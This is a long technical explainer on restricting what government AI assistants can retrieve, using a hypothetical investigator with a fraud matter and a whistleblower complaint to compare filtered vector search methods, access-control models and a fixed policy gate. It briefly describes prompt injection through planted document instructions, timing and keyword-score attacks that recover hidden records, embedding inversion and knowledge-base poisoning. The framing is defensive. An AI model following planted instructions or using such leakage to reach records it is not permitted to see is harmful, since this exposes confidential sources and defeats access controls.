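# Permission-aware retrieval and matter-scoped sessions for government AI assistants

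## How an AI assistant reaches government records

Government agencies increasingly give their staff AI assistants that answer questions from the agency's files. An employee types a question in ordinary language, software searches the files, and a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) writes an answer from the results. Permission-aware retrieval and matter-scoped sessions are two ways of limiting what such an assistant can reach. With permission-aware retrieval, the search applies the employee's access rights before any text reaches the model. A matter-scoped session is narrower because it limits the whole conversation to one matter, which is an authorised piece of official work with its own number, such as an investigation or a lawsuit.

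Investigators already use such tools. The US Department of Homeland Security listed more than 200 AI uses in its January 2026 inventory, nearly 37% more than in July 2025, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the arm of the department's Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) that pursues smuggling, trafficking and financial crime, released the Athena AI Assistant in September 2026. Athena drafts documents, analyses uploads and organises case files in workspaces, according to ExecutiveGov's *Shawn Fallah Wants HSI Agents Freed for Judgment Calls* (2026). Biometric Update's *ICE seeks AI platform to analyze billions of investigative records* reports that ICE has also asked vendors about a platform that would let users query billions of investigative records in plain language. Putting one case's files in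 a workspace is easier than keeping the assistant out of every other case, which requires separate mechanisms.

In this hypothetical example, an agency investigator works on two matters. Matter 26-0117 concerns procurement fraud by several firms. Matter 26-0342 is a confidential whistleblower complaint about one of those firms. The agency's assistant searches 1,000,000 passages, and the investigator's general access rights cover 100,000 of them. Those 100,000 include 2,000 passages from matter 26-0117 and 3,000 from matter 26-0342, with no overlap between the two sets. While working on the fraud matter, the investigator asks the assistant who approved the price increases at the firm involved in both matters.

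### From question to answer

A government AI assistant usually uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document store and gives the passages it finds to the language model before the model answers. The model can then draw on records that were never in its training data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls RAG the architecture of nearly every enterprise deployment.

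Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each record into passages and runs each passage through an embedding model, which produces a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents the passage's meaning. Passages about similar things get similar embeddings. The embeddings go into a vector index, which can quickly find the ones closest to any given list of numbers. Treating the embeddings as anonymised would be a mistake. Darapaneni and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which Morris and others recovered most of a text from its embedding, so anyone who can read the index can more or less read the records.

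The investigator's question then goes through the following steps, and a check could stand at each of them.

1. The investigator signs in. The system now has an identity and the rights that go with it. A check here can keep out a former employee, but it cannot sort one record from another.
2. The embedding model turns the question into numbers. A check can come first, and refuse to go on until the investigator has named a matter.
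3. The index returns the passages whose embeddings lie closest to the question's, perhaps the top ten. A check before the search decides which passages compete for those ten places: all 1,000,000, the investigator's 100,000, or the 2,000 in matter 26-0117.
4. Software copies the passages into the context window, which is the text a model has before it when it produces an answer. A check between the search and the copying can still throw a passage out. Afterwards it is too late, because the model has the text.
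5. The model writes an answer. A check can examine the answer before it appears on the investigator's screen, though by now it can only limit the damage.
6. The model may search again instead of answering. If a manager's name turned up in the first ten passages, the model can write a new query about that manager, and the search and the copying happen again with nobody typing. Every repeat needs the same check as the original search.
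7. The system keeps something: the conversation, a log, sometimes a stored answer for the next person with a similar question. A check here governs what stays and which later session can reach it.

RAG itself includes none of these checks. The search ranks passages by relevance, and *ContextNest* (2026), a paper on governing what AI agents read, argues that control over the documents has to come from a layer outside the search. Engineers usually build that layer's access controls by filtering on data attached to each passage, keeping separate indexes or putting a gateway in front of the database, according to *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026).

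When the system checks permissions makes a large difference. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends enforcing access before the vector search whenever possible, so that documents the user cannot read don't influence the results. The common alternative is to fetch the closest passages first and check permissions afterwards. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) cites work by Namboothiri in which this approach exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of base queries.

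Filters on the wording of questions and answers are a poor substitute for checking permissions on each document. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that paraphrase can get past such filters. More basically, a request for a colleague's case file reads exactly like a request for one's own. Darapaneni and colleagues reflect this in an illustrative calculation of layered defences, which assumes that classifiers on the question and the answer stop none of the unauthorised retrievals, while a check on each document stops 98%. They did not measure these rates, but zero looks about right for the classifiers.

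An early check is not enough either, because a document that the user is allowed to read can contain instructions planted by an attacker, and the model may follow them once the text is in its context window. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore concludes that verifying identity before the search is insufficient.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys controls for AI agents, meaning assistants that choose their own next steps. An agent that searches repeatedly may discover which records it needs only after it has looked at others, so nobody can list them all when the work starts. Zhou and Zhang want a separate authorisation decision at each boundary that information crosses, since permission to read a document does not necessarily include permission to send it anywhere. For some agencies, this problem is still mostly in the future.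 In May 2026, ICE's chief information officer called the agency's work with agents minimal (FedScoop, *ICE work with AI agents is minimal, CIO says*, 2026).

### Who may read what

Any of these checks needs a rule to apply, and agencies had rules about files long before they had assistants.

Role-based access control gives each user one or more predefined roles, which determine the documents the user can open. *ARBITER* (2025), a paper on access filters for RAG, calls it the traditional arrangement in enterprises. In the invented agency, everyone with the role of procurement investigator can read procurement files. This is cheap to run and easy to explain, but it does not distinguish one procurement investigation from another.

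Attribute-based access control compares properties of the person, the record, the action and the circumstances. A rule might let contracts division investigators on agency computers read, but not export, procurement records below a certain sensitivity. The matter number can be one of the properties, so a rule can limit access to records from matter 26-0117, provided someone has attached the right number to each record.

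Relationship-based access control decides who may read a record by following links between people and records. An investigator assigned to matter 26-0117 may read an invoice because the matter contains it. Darapaneni and colleagues give a similar example from insurance. A claims officer may see claim 4471 because it is in her queue, but may not see claim 4472, even though her role is the same for both. If her manager moves 4471 to another queue, the link breaks and she should lose access to the claim.

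Need-to-know is the principle that a person should open a record only when the task in hand requires it, even if the computer would allow them to open it anyway. The FBI's rules for users of its systems make each user responsible for following this principle. "Even where granted access", users may open files only on a need-to-know basis and for authorised tasks.

That duty works reasonably well when a person opens files one at a time, because each opening is a choice and is recorded under that person's name. With an assistant, the investigator no longer chooses the files. When the investigator asks about price increases, the software compares the question with every passage it can reach, and the investigator learns which files it used only afterwards, if at all. The investigator probably cannot keep a promise about which files to use when someone else's software picks them.

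Much therefore depends on how much the assistant can reach. General access rights are wider than any one matter because a role has to cover all the work its holder might do in a year, colleagues stand in for each other, and rights outlast the need for them. The Treasury's tax inspector general found that, of nearly 21,500 Internal Revenue Service staff who took deferred resignation, roughly 17,000 could still get into the main agency network while on leave in June 2025. FedScoop's *IRS systems were accessible to thousands of staffers on leave, watchdog finds* adds that the agency had cut off more than 15,000 of them by that August.

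Cleaning up stale rights would help, but it would not solve the hypothetical investigator's problem. The two matters together hold 5,000 of the 100,000 passages the investigator may read. The investigator also has every right to read the whistleblower's complaint, and if it concerns the firm's pricing, it may well be the closest match to a question on that subject. A search that correctly enforces general access rights could therefore put four passages from the complaint among the top ten. If the investigator pastes the answer into the fraud file, the whistleblower's account goes in too, and the defendants' lawyers may one day read that file.

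### What a matter number stands for

A matter number identifies a piece of work. Someone with the authority to do so opened it on a stated legal basis, assigned particular people to it, and will eventually close it. Software can use the legal basis, assigned staff and status to check whether this type of work permits access to this type of record, whether this person is on the case, and whether the case is still open.

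Opening a case at the FBI can involve a lot of procedure. Congress's audit office, GAO (2026), described the bureau's requirements for opening and conducting assessments, its lowest tier of inquiry, and reviewed how many it opened and then closed from 2018 through 2024. More sensitive investigations also have their own access lists. Christopher O'Leary, a former FBI special agent, told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) in writing that restricted files are open to a defined group of cleared and assigned personnel, and that supervisors, FBI lawyers and prosecutors review whether the investigation has proper grounds. O'Leary had not administered such files and was defending the practice against critics, but his description fits what is public about the software. Sentinel, the bureau's case system, gives every document one of three access levels: unrestricted, restricted or prohibited. If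 someone without permission to view a prohibited case runs a search, the results show nothing from the case, not even a sign that it exists, according to a 2021 inspector general's footnote quoted in a partisan article in The Federalist, *Latest FBI Revelations Show The Mueller Special Counsel Was A Cover-Up* (2025).

A case number on a record does not by itself keep the record inside the case. HSI's case system holds information on people, businesses and vehicles alongside investigative reports and approval workflows. In January 2026, an HSI agent used it to create records on eight people in Maine, where observers were watching immigration arrests. Biometric Update's *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* reports that the government has since acknowledged that one of those records led to a stop at the Canadian border in March. Other systems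 could read the record and used it for a different purpose.

Written records of why someone opened a document also do little to settle disputes over access. Baltimore's inspector general, Isabel Mercedes Cumming, had broad access to city files for years. In The Banner's *Should an inspector general have ‘unfettered access’?*, she said that a document must relate to an investigation before her office looks at it, and that the office then adds a form to the case file. The mayor cut off her access to the law department's records in January 2026. By September he was accusing her of "snooping on people's emails", while she maintained that every access was for an active investigation, according to CBS News' *Senior Baltimore employee under investigation sought to cut inspector general access*. The form records a reason for opening a document but doesn't stop anyone from opening it. A check in the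 search software could both record the reason and block access.

### What a court can ask for

Investigative agencies have a practical reason to want AI tools they can audit. Peter Hatch, principal assistant director of the Office of Intelligence at Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), explained it at an industry event in Washington on November 12, 2026. HSI's work is subject to discovery, the procedure through which each side in a court case obtains evidence from the other. FedScoop's *Homeland Security Investigations needs auditable AI, official says* reports that this covers emails, notes, and investigators' inputs to AI tools and the resulting outputs. Investigators who use AI in building a case have to document it in their reports. When HSI acquires a tool, it asks whether staff can audit the outputs and reach the source documents. Hatch contrasted HSI's position with that of Customs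 and Border Protection and the Coast Guard, which have special authorities that do not require probable cause.

Hatch described an investigation that yielded terabytes of financial information, which the team used AI to structure in three days. One team member estimated that this would have taken three months without AI, and the boss said they would not have tried. MeriTalk's *AI is Saving Federal Agents Months of Work, DHS Official Says* reports that the AI's output let the team map transactions that people could later verify by hand. That verification makes the results usable in court.

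An audit of sources can answer only some of the questions a defence lawyer might ask. If the assistant's answer about the price increases cites its ten passages perfectly, the investigator can show where every statement came from. But the citations do not show whether the investigator had grounds to consult the whistleblower's complaint for the fraud case, and the model may have received passages that it did not cite. To answer those questions, the agency needs a record of everything that entered the context window and of the matter that justified each item.

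Confining the assistant to one matter also creates a serious problem for discovery, because American prosecutors must disclose evidence favourable to the defendant. O'Leary told the senators that legal standards, not Sentinel's access settings, determine what the government has to hand over. That is surely correct as law, but someone has to find the evidence first. If the whistleblower's complaint clears one of the managers in the fraud case, an assistant confined to 26-0117 will return nothing about it, and the investigator may conclude that no such evidence exists. The duty to disclose still applies, so someone with wider access has to run that search under separate authority.

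The claim to test is that an agency can build an assistant in which every record reaching the model can be tied to an authorised matter. For any passage in the context window, the agency should be able to name the matter and show that it was open at that moment, that the person asking was assigned to it, and that its legal basis covered the passage. This has to hold even for passages the model never cites, results of the model's own follow-up searches, and text left over from earlier conversations. A single passage that can't be tied to an authorised matter is a counterexample. Even if every passage is properly authorised, several together may reveal something that none of them reveals alone.

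## Searching only the records a user may read

Permission-aware retrieval takes a question, a number k and the set of passages the requester may read, and finds the k passages in that set whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A search fails if it returns a forbidden passage or misses one of the k closest permitted passages. Misses are harder to notice, and engineers measure them with recall, the share of those k passages that the search found.

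Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, describe a stricter goal called isolation, under which users learn nothing about records they may not read. A system can withhold every forbidden passage and still fail to achieve isolation, because hidden records can affect the order of the visible ones or the time a search takes.

### How a vector index finds neighbours

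The simplest way to find the closest passages is to compare the question with every passage in the store. This always finds them, but in the hypothetical agency it takes a million comparisons per question. Most vector indexes therefore use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which checks only a small part of the store and occasionally misses a close passage.

HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) is one of the most common methods. It links each passage to a few dozen others with similar embeddings, forming a web. Several layers above this web contain fewer passages and longer links. A search enters at the top, moves to whichever neighbour is closer to the question, and drops down a layer when no neighbour is closer. At the bottom, it keeps a shortlist of the best candidates and checks their neighbours until the shortlist stops improving. The length of the shortlist is the beam width.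 Engineers usually set it to five or ten times k, so a search for ten passages might keep 100 candidates. A wider beam finds more of the true nearest neighbours but takes longer.

The links depend only on similarity, so an invoice from the fraud matter may link directly to the whistleblower's complaint.

### Where to put the check

Post-filtering searches the whole store and then discards whatever the requester may not read. It needs only one index and one copy of each passage. It counts as permission-aware retrieval if the discarding happens before any text enters the context window. But the filter can only remove passages, so if the hundred closest matches all come from other people's cases, the investigator gets nothing, even if good passages they may read rank slightly lower.

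The filter also has to be right every time, which is a reason to use fixed rules. In *A Database-Independent LLM Framework for Real-Time Authorization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yesil, Gultekin and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model make the access decisions after the search. They added markings such as "confidential" to 167 project posters from six Belgian research organisations and tested the model on them. It decided correctly 93% of the time overall, and 78% of the time when judging from images. If errors were independent, a model that is 93% accurate would get all ten passages of a typical search right slightly less than half the time. A lookup in a permissions table doesn't have this problem, although the table itself can be wrong.

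In-filtering checks permissions while the search moves through the index. Chen and Taipalus (2026), in *Metadata-aware RAG for Enforcing Access Control and Metadata-based Filtering*, built a small example with the vector database Qdrant. They stored 16,412 medical question-and-answer pairs, each with a category such as symptoms or treatment, and gave each user role a list of permitted categories. The database returned only pairs that matched the question and belonged to a permitted category.

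In-filtering gets harder as the permitted set shrinks. A permitted passage may link almost entirely to forbidden ones, so a search that can follow links only to permitted passages reaches dead ends. *ACORN* (Patel, Kraft and colleagues, 2024) gives each passage more links so that enough remain after filtering. In its own tests, it handled between 2 and 1,000 times as many queries per second as earlier methods at 90% recall. But the number of extra links grows as the smallest permitted set shrinks. Matter 26-0117 holds one passage in 500, so by the usual rule each passage would need 500 times as many links, or 8,000 instead of 16. Filtered-DiskANN (2023) uses the permission labels to choose the links. It needs the labels when it builds the index, which is awkward for an agency that opens new matters every week.

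Pre-filtering first works out which records the user may read, then searches only those. The system can do this when the user asks a question, or it can keep a separate index for each role or matter. Separate indexes avoid searching forbidden passages, but passages shared by several groups must be stored in several indexes. Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025) measured the extra storage in *HoneyBee*, using 1,000 simulated users and 100 roles. Compared with a single shared index, one index per role took between 3.5 and 7 times the storage, and one index per combination of roles took up to 408 times the storage when users could hold as many as nine roles.

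### The cost of forbidden passages

Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, give a formula for how much filtering widens a search. They call an index pure for a role if someone with that role may read everything in it, and impure otherwise. The inflation factor of an impure index is the number of passages in it divided by the number the role may read, rounded up. The search multiplies its beam width by this factor so that enough permitted passages remain after filtering.

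The time a search takes is then roughly

cost = a × log₂(index size) + b × (beam width) + c

where a, b and c depend on the machine and the embeddings. For embeddings of 128 numbers and 16 links per passage, Han and colleagues measured a = 0.0821, b = 0.1159 and c = 2.3110. With these values the size of the index hardly matters. Going from 2,000 passages to 1,000,000 adds 0.7 to a cost of about 15, while widening the beam from 100 to 1,000 adds 104. Nearly all of the expense comes from looking at candidates that the filter will throw away.

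The investigator may read 100,000 of the agency's 1,000,000 passages, so the inflation factor for general access rights is 10. The factor is 500 for matter 26-0117, which has 2,000 passages. The table gives the formula's results for a search for ten passages with an ordinary beam width of 100.

| Index searched | Rights applied | Inflation factor | Beam width needed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
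| All 1,000,000 passages | General | 10 | 1,000 | 120 |
| All 1,000,000 passages | Matter 26-0117 | 500 | 50,000 | 5,800 |
| The investigator's 100,000 | General | 1 | 100 | 15 |
| The investigator's 100,000 | Matter 26-0117 | 50 | 5,000 | 580 |
| The matter's 2,000 | Matter 26-0117 | 1 | 100 | 15 |

A beam of 50,000 is far outside ordinary use, so the 5,800 is only a rough indication. In any case, there would be no reason to keep 50,000 candidates to find ten passages in a set of 2,000, because the software could read all 2,000. Han and colleagues found that comparing the question with every passage is faster than HNSW for sets below about 2,600 to 3,000. The matter is below that threshold, so it needs no graph, and a full scan would require less than the 15 in the last row.

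Without the wider beam, many searches would find too few permitted passages or none, which would be worse than a slow search. Of the usual 100 candidates from the full store, an average of 0.2 would belong to matter 26-0117, and about 82% of searches would find no permitted passage. With general rights, the 100 candidates would include ten permitted passages on average, but nearly half of searches would find fewer than ten.

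These figures assume that permitted passages are spread evenly among the rest, so that any hundred candidates are a fair sample, but real records are uneven. An investigator who asks about the fraud case will tend to use its vocabulary, so the case's passages probably cluster near the question and more candidates pass the filter than the figures predict. Fewer can pass when cases are similar, as procurement investigations are. A question about who approved price increases will match approval memos from every pricing case in the archive.

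Han and colleagues tested the unfavourable case by drawing questions from data that the role could not read. Recall fell to between 0.90 and 0.93 for a single shared index with post-filtering, but stayed at 0.99 or above when searching pure indexes. They also show that a widened search is reliable only if it reaches the tenth permitted passage. Nobody knows in advance how far away that passage is, so the inflation factor is a guess based on the average.

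### Between one index and many

Most organisations have room for some duplicate storage but not for an index for every role. Han and colleagues describe this tradeoff with two ratios. Storage amplification is the number of passages stored, counting duplicates, divided by the number of distinct passages. Query amplification is the average work a search takes divided by the work it would take with a pure index for every role. A single shared index has a storage amplification of 1 but is slow to search. Pure indexes for every role have a query amplification of 1 but needed between 5.3 and 15.1 times the storage in the three datasets the researchers tested.

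Their method, VEDA, starts by sorting passages into blocks according to exactly which roles may read them. Suppose that only auditors may read one block of 10,000 passages, and both auditors and lawyers may read another block of 10,000. VEDA can do two things with these blocks:

- It can copy the shared block into the auditors' index. Auditors then search one pure index, lawyers keep the original block, and the agency stores 10,000 extra passages.
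- It can merge the two blocks into one index. This takes no extra storage, and the index is still pure for auditors. For lawyers it is now half forbidden, so their inflation factor rises from 1 to 2.

VEDA makes the copies that save the most search time per added passage until it reaches a storage limit, then merges blocks where that lowers the average search time. A faster version, EffVEDA, estimates the savings more simply and doesn't keep recalculating them. On a dataset of a million items, EffVEDA planned the layout in 2 to 4 seconds, compared with 77 to 1,339 seconds for VEDA.

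A role may still need to search several indexes, some of them impure. VEDA handles this with coordinated search. It first searches the pure indexes and small blocks and notes the tenth-best passage's distance from the query. It then searches each impure index with an ordinary beam. If the tenth candidate there, permitted or not, is no closer than the tenth-best passage already found, VEDA stops searching that index, because nothing else in it is likely to improve the answer. Otherwise it widens the beam. In tests by Han and colleagues, at least 68% of visits to an impure index did not need the wider beam.

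Two earlier systems also use multiple indexes. HoneyBee groups roles into overlapping partitions within a storage limit. Zhong and colleagues compared it with PostgreSQL's row-level security, a form of post-filtering, on a million rows of Wikipedia text. When roles formed a tidy hierarchy, HoneyBee ran up to six times as fast with 1.4 times the storage. With randomly assigned permissions, it was only 1.3 times as fast with 1.9 times the storage. *SIEVE* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses past queries to choose which indexes to build. It then runs each new query using the option that needs the least computation, which may be a full scan.

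Han and colleagues compared these methods on a million image embeddings (SIFT-1M), about two million text embeddings (PAPER) and 212,404 embeddings of Amazon book reviews (AMZN). They generated the permissions from a benchmark of organisational access rules, with 64 to 87 roles. Each query came from one role, and every role was equally likely. The methods with a storage budget could use 10% more storage than a single copy of the data. The table shows queries per second at a beam width of 100.

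| Method | SIFT-1M | PAPER | AMZN |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared index with post-filtering | 24 | 5 | 33 |
| HoneyBee | 163 | 60 | 373 |
| SIEVE | 865 | 492 | 1,076 |
| EffVEDA | 1,913 | 2,121 | 3,089 |
| VEDA | 2,024 | 3,010 | 3,158 |
| A pure index for every role | 5,766 | 5,788 | 3,050 |

VEDA was 2.2 times as fast as SIEVE on SIFT-1M, 5.6 times as fast on PAPER and 2.6 times as fast on AMZN, averaged over beam widths from 10 to 1,000. It was 13.2, 42.6 and 8.7 times as fast as HoneyBee on the same three datasets. One version of ACORN was slightly faster than VEDA on SIFT-1M in the same setting, at 2,118 queries per second, but its recall there stayed below 0.40.

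VEDA's designers ran this comparison, and its 10% storage budget probably doesn't suit HoneyBee, whose best result used 40%. The advantage over SIEVE mostly disappeared on SIFT-1M when users held several roles and could read much of the data. For queries that covered more than 80% of the data, Han and colleagues switched to a single shared index with filtering. These limits don't change the main result for narrow permissions, because the gap between post-filtering and the other methods is so large.

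### Why matters are easier than roles

Limiting a search to one matter can greatly increase or reduce the computation it needs, depending on the index. With a shared index and a filter, going from the investigator's general rights to matter 26-0117 multiplies the estimated computation by almost 50. The same restriction reduces computation if the matter's passages are stored together.

Storing them together should also take little extra space. Role-based indexes need so much storage because roles overlap. A single memo may be open to auditors, lawyers and procurement staff. Most case records belong to one matter, so an agency could give each matter its own index and duplicate only the records that belong to more than one. General material such as procurement manuals could go in a common index that every session also searches. An agency that keeps its existing shared index for other work would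 store everything roughly twice, which is still far less than 15 times.

Small matters can be searched with a full scan instead of a graph. A full scan has perfect recall, at least in the sense that it finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Large matters will need their own HNSW index. An investigation with terabytes of financial records has far more than 3,000 passages, but its index would still contain only that matter's records.

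VEDA may be unnecessary for an assistant that works on only one matter at a time. It addresses heavily overlapping permissions, and a matter number removes most of that overlap, as long as each record is labeled with the correct number.

### Traces of hidden records

There are two arguments against searching a shared index and filtering afterwards: the resources it uses, and the risk that the results reveal something about records the user never sees.

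Keyword search is the clearest example because it gives more weight to rare words and usually measures rarity by counting the documents across the whole store that contain each word. Suppose an unusual supplier name appears in one invoice in matter 26-0117. If the name also appears in the whistleblower's complaint, it becomes slightly less rare, and the invoice's relevance score drops. The score then depends on the complaint, even though the investigator can see only the invoice. Many RAG systems are exposed to this because they combine embeddings with keyword search, a design that *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes as mainstream.

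Researchers have known for years that such scores can reveal whether a particular word appears in hidden files. Espiritu and Cash credit Büttcher and Clarke with showing this in systems such as Apple's Spotlight, and Wang and others later showed it for several cloud services, including GitHub. Software makers mostly treated testing one word at a time as a limited threat. Espiritu and Cash showed that the threat is more serious by combining many queries to recover terms and approximate text from hidden documents in Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, two widely used search engines.

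They also recovered complete hidden rows from a PostgreSQL database by measuring how long queries took. PostgreSQL can check permissions before it runs the user's query, but then it often can't use its indexes and has to read the whole table. To avoid this, it runs certain simple comparisons first, then checks permissions only on the rows that match. The check takes time, so a query that matches a hidden row takes slightly longer than one that matches nothing.

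Their remedy is to build the permission into the index. In their example, doctors may see only patients at their own site, so they put the site number first in the index and rewrote the access rule so that the database could use it. The database then reads only rows from the doctor's site. Before these changes, their test correctly showed every time whether a hidden row existed. Afterwards, it did no better than chance. Making only one of the two changes had no effect.

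This approach slows down searches by staff who are entitled to search across sites, becomes impractical when a table has many indexed columns, and doesn't work for complicated rules that require checking each row. Matching a matter number is about as simple as a rule can be, so the approach should work well here.

For keyword scores, the equivalent is to count words separately within each matter. This makes rankings somewhat less accurate, because 2,000 passages are a small sample for judging how rare a word is. The software should also count results only after applying permissions, because a message such as "14 results, 4 hidden" reveals that four relevant records exist elsewhere. The drawback is that users can't tell whether a file is empty or closed to them.

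Coordinated search probably also leaks information through its timing, because forbidden passages in the impure index partly determine whether it widens the beam, and so how long it takes. Han and colleagues measured speed and recall but not leakage. An agency that needs strict isolation should use only pure indexes and store the additional copies they require.

An investigator who types a few questions a day into an assistant that shows no scores is unlikely to learn much this way. Espiritu and Cash note that a busy system or a limit on queries makes the timing attack harder, and that an application between the user and the database restricts which queries are possible. The risk is greater with an AI agent that can write its own database queries and send thousands of them.

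### Protecting the index itself

Anyone who copies the index file bypasses the permission checks and can turn the embeddings back into text, an attack called embedding inversion. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* lists searching over encrypted data as one possible defence. Homomorphic encryption lets software compare embeddings without decrypting them, but this is much slower than ordinary search. Adding random noise to the embeddings takes less computation, but noise that hides the text also makes the search less accurate.

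For a single agency, ordinary precautions are probably more useful: encrypting the stored files, restricting who can read them and deleting embeddings along with their records. Giving each matter a separate index with its own encryption key also helps, because a stolen key then exposes only that matter rather than a million passages. However, the agency has many more keys to manage, and if it loses one, that index is unusable until someone rebuilds it.

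A pure index can still contain false documents. If somebody plants one in matter 26-0117, a search limited to that matter will return it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 135 studies in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They found that 42 of the 64 papers on attacks describe attacks that start by tampering with the stored knowledge, while only 4 of the 56 papers on defences focus on protecting it. One protection is to record where each document came from, which means extra work whenever staff add a file.

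### When permissions change

An index reflects the permissions in force at its last update. If a court seals a document at noon and the index updates at midnight, people who are no longer allowed to read the document can still find it in searches for twelve hours.

A second check closes this gap. After the search, the software looks up each of the ten passages in the agency's current permission records and drops any that the investigator may no longer read. Ten lookups take little computation, but the answer has to wait for another system, and the software must fail closed, which means refusing access when it can't complete a check. The second check can only remove passages, so if someone adds a document to the matter at noon, the search still won't find it until the index updates.

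Some index designs are harder to update quickly than others. Han and colleagues warn that removing one role's passages from a single shared graph can break the links between the remaining passages and force a complete rebuild. In VEDA, revoking a role's access to a passage moves the passage to a different block and affects only the indexes that hold the old or new block. The layout gradually becomes less efficient, and the system has to plan it again after a large change. They outline this procedure but leave continuous updating to future work, so its speed in practice is unknown.

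Staff changes are simpler. In HoneyBee, adding or removing a user changes only a table that matches people to indexes. An index for each matter would work the same way. If the agency takes the investigator off the fraud case, it changes one line in the list of assigned staff and leaves the index unchanged. Handling a conversation already under way is a separate problem.

### Following links to other records

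Some assistants search a knowledge graph as well as a vector index. A knowledge graph stores people, companies and documents as points and the relationships between them as links. The links help answer questions that no single passage answers. For example, the assistant might find an invoice, follow a link to the firm that issued it, and then collect everything else connected to that firm.

In the hypothetical agency, those other connections include the whistleblower's complaint. The search started from an invoice the user was permitted to read and passed the permission check, but two steps later it reached matter 26-0342. Xu and colleagues reviewed several studies on extracting private information through the neighbourhoods of such graphs.

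One solution is to check permissions each time the software follows a link in the graph, which adds a lookup per link. The entries that the links connect also need care, because the entry for a firm involved in two matters may contain a description that draws on both. Building a separate graph for each matter avoids both problems, but it also removes the connections between cases, which may be the reason the agency wanted a graph.

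### Answers that seem complete

All of these measures cause silent omission. They leave material out, the model writes a fluent answer from what remains, and the investigator may reasonably assume that the answer covers everything.

Some omissions come from the search itself. Zhong and colleagues compared methods at a recall of 0.95, at which a search for ten passages misses an average of one passage in every two searches. A full scan of a small matter avoids those misses but still returns only ten passages. If thirty memos discuss the price increases and the manager who approved them is named only in the twelfth result, the name won't reach the model. Retrieving more passages reduces this risk but makes the prompt longer and more expensive. The assistant can also report how many passages in the matter matched the question, which is harmless as long as the count covers only records the user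 may read.

Omissions caused by permissions are harder to report. In the system that Chen and Taipalus built, a language model identifies which categories of information a question asks for, and the software drops any that the user's role does not allow. The system then answers from the remaining categories and can add an optional warning that access was restricted. Without the warning, a user who asks about two topics but is allowed to read about only one could get a confident answer to half the question.

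A warning about restricted records is fairly safe with medical records because everyone knows they contain treatments. In an investigation, the warning itself can reveal confidential information. If the assistant mentions restricted records only when a question touches the whistleblower's complaint, a colleague without access to that matter could discover the complaint by asking about one firm after another.

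Every answer could include a fixed notice that the assistant searched only matter 26-0117, with the date of the last index update. The notice would reveal nothing about hidden records because it would appear whether or not relevant records exist elsewhere. However, people stop reading notices that never change, and this one wouldn't help the investigator decide when a wider search is worth requesting.

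## Who decides which records are permitted

Every search method described so far assumes the set of permitted records is already known. Producing that set involves writing a rule, labelling the records and applying the rule. A label is any data attached to a record that the access software reads. In the hypothetical agency, an official writes a rule that only staff assigned to a whistleblower complaint may read its records, and a clerk labels the complaint with the number 26-0342. When someone asks the assistant a question, the software uses the label to check whether that person is assigned to the complaint, and lets the complaint through only if they are.

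A language model could apply access rules, label records or write the rules, but its mistakes would affect more records or people in some of these jobs than in others. If it misapplies a rule, it gets one request wrong. A wrong label exposes or hides one record for everyone until somebody corrects it, and a badly written rule can affect every record it covers.

### A gate with six inputs

*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model out of the access decision entirely. It starts from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy means information flowing in ways that suit its context. The theory describes each flow by five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it passes, such as medical confidentiality. A flow is appropriate only if all five fit the norms of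 the setting. For example, a whistleblower's complaint can properly go to the investigator who handles complaints, but putting the same text in the fraud file breaks the terms on which the whistleblower gave it.

Applying contextual integrity means judging flows against norms, which somebody has to supply. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, may limit who can see a clinical record without specifying which nurse should see a particular patient's. In Privacy Conductor, a policy authority, which can be a person, an organisation or a law, settles such questions in advance. A policy gate then applies the policy. The gate is software outside the model that permits or refuses each access by fixed rules, and the assistant can reach the document store only through it.

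The gate's decision depends on six inputs. Three describe the person asking: their role, the context they are acting in, and their assignments, meaning the people whose records they have an authorised reason to see. The other three describe the document: which roles may receive it, its sensitivity tier, and whom it is about. The gate checks them in order.

1. If the person has no active role, it refuses.
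2. If the role carries no authority in the current context, it refuses. A doctor doing administrative work can't use the doctor's role to open a chart.
3. If the role is not on the document's list of permitted roles, it refuses.
4. If the document is about a particular person, its tier requires an assignment, and the requester has no assignment to that person, it refuses.
5. Otherwise it permits access.

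The system refuses access by default, so no one can open a document with an empty list of permitted roles. A person may see only the kinds of records their role permits, and only for the people they are assigned to. With roles alone, any doctor in the clinic could open any patient's chart.

The wording of a request does not affect which records are permitted. An investigator who tells the assistant that the matter is urgent, or that the director has approved access, gets the same records as one who doesn't. An AI agent following instructions that an attacker hid in a document also gets no additional records. If a model decided access based on the request, such claims or instructions could change its decision.

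The gate would still release the whistleblower's complaint while the hypothetical investigator is working on the fraud matter, because the investigator has a suitable role and is assigned to the complaint. None of the gate's six inputs identifies which matter the investigator is working on. The agency would need to add a check that compares the record's matter number with the session's.

### When a model writes the labels

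A fixed gate depends on accurate labels, and labelling an archive by hand is slow. A faster option is to have a language model label every document once and let the gate enforce those labels. Thornton and colleagues tested this on an invented medical clinic.

The researchers wrote labels by hand for 105 synthetic documents and created 24 users, including doctors, nurses, patients and IT contractors. Pairing every user with every document gave 2,520 possible requests. The handwritten policy permitted 259 and refused 2,261, and the gate reproduced all 2,520 decisions. This result mainly confirms that the code applies the policy correctly, so any later error must come from a label.

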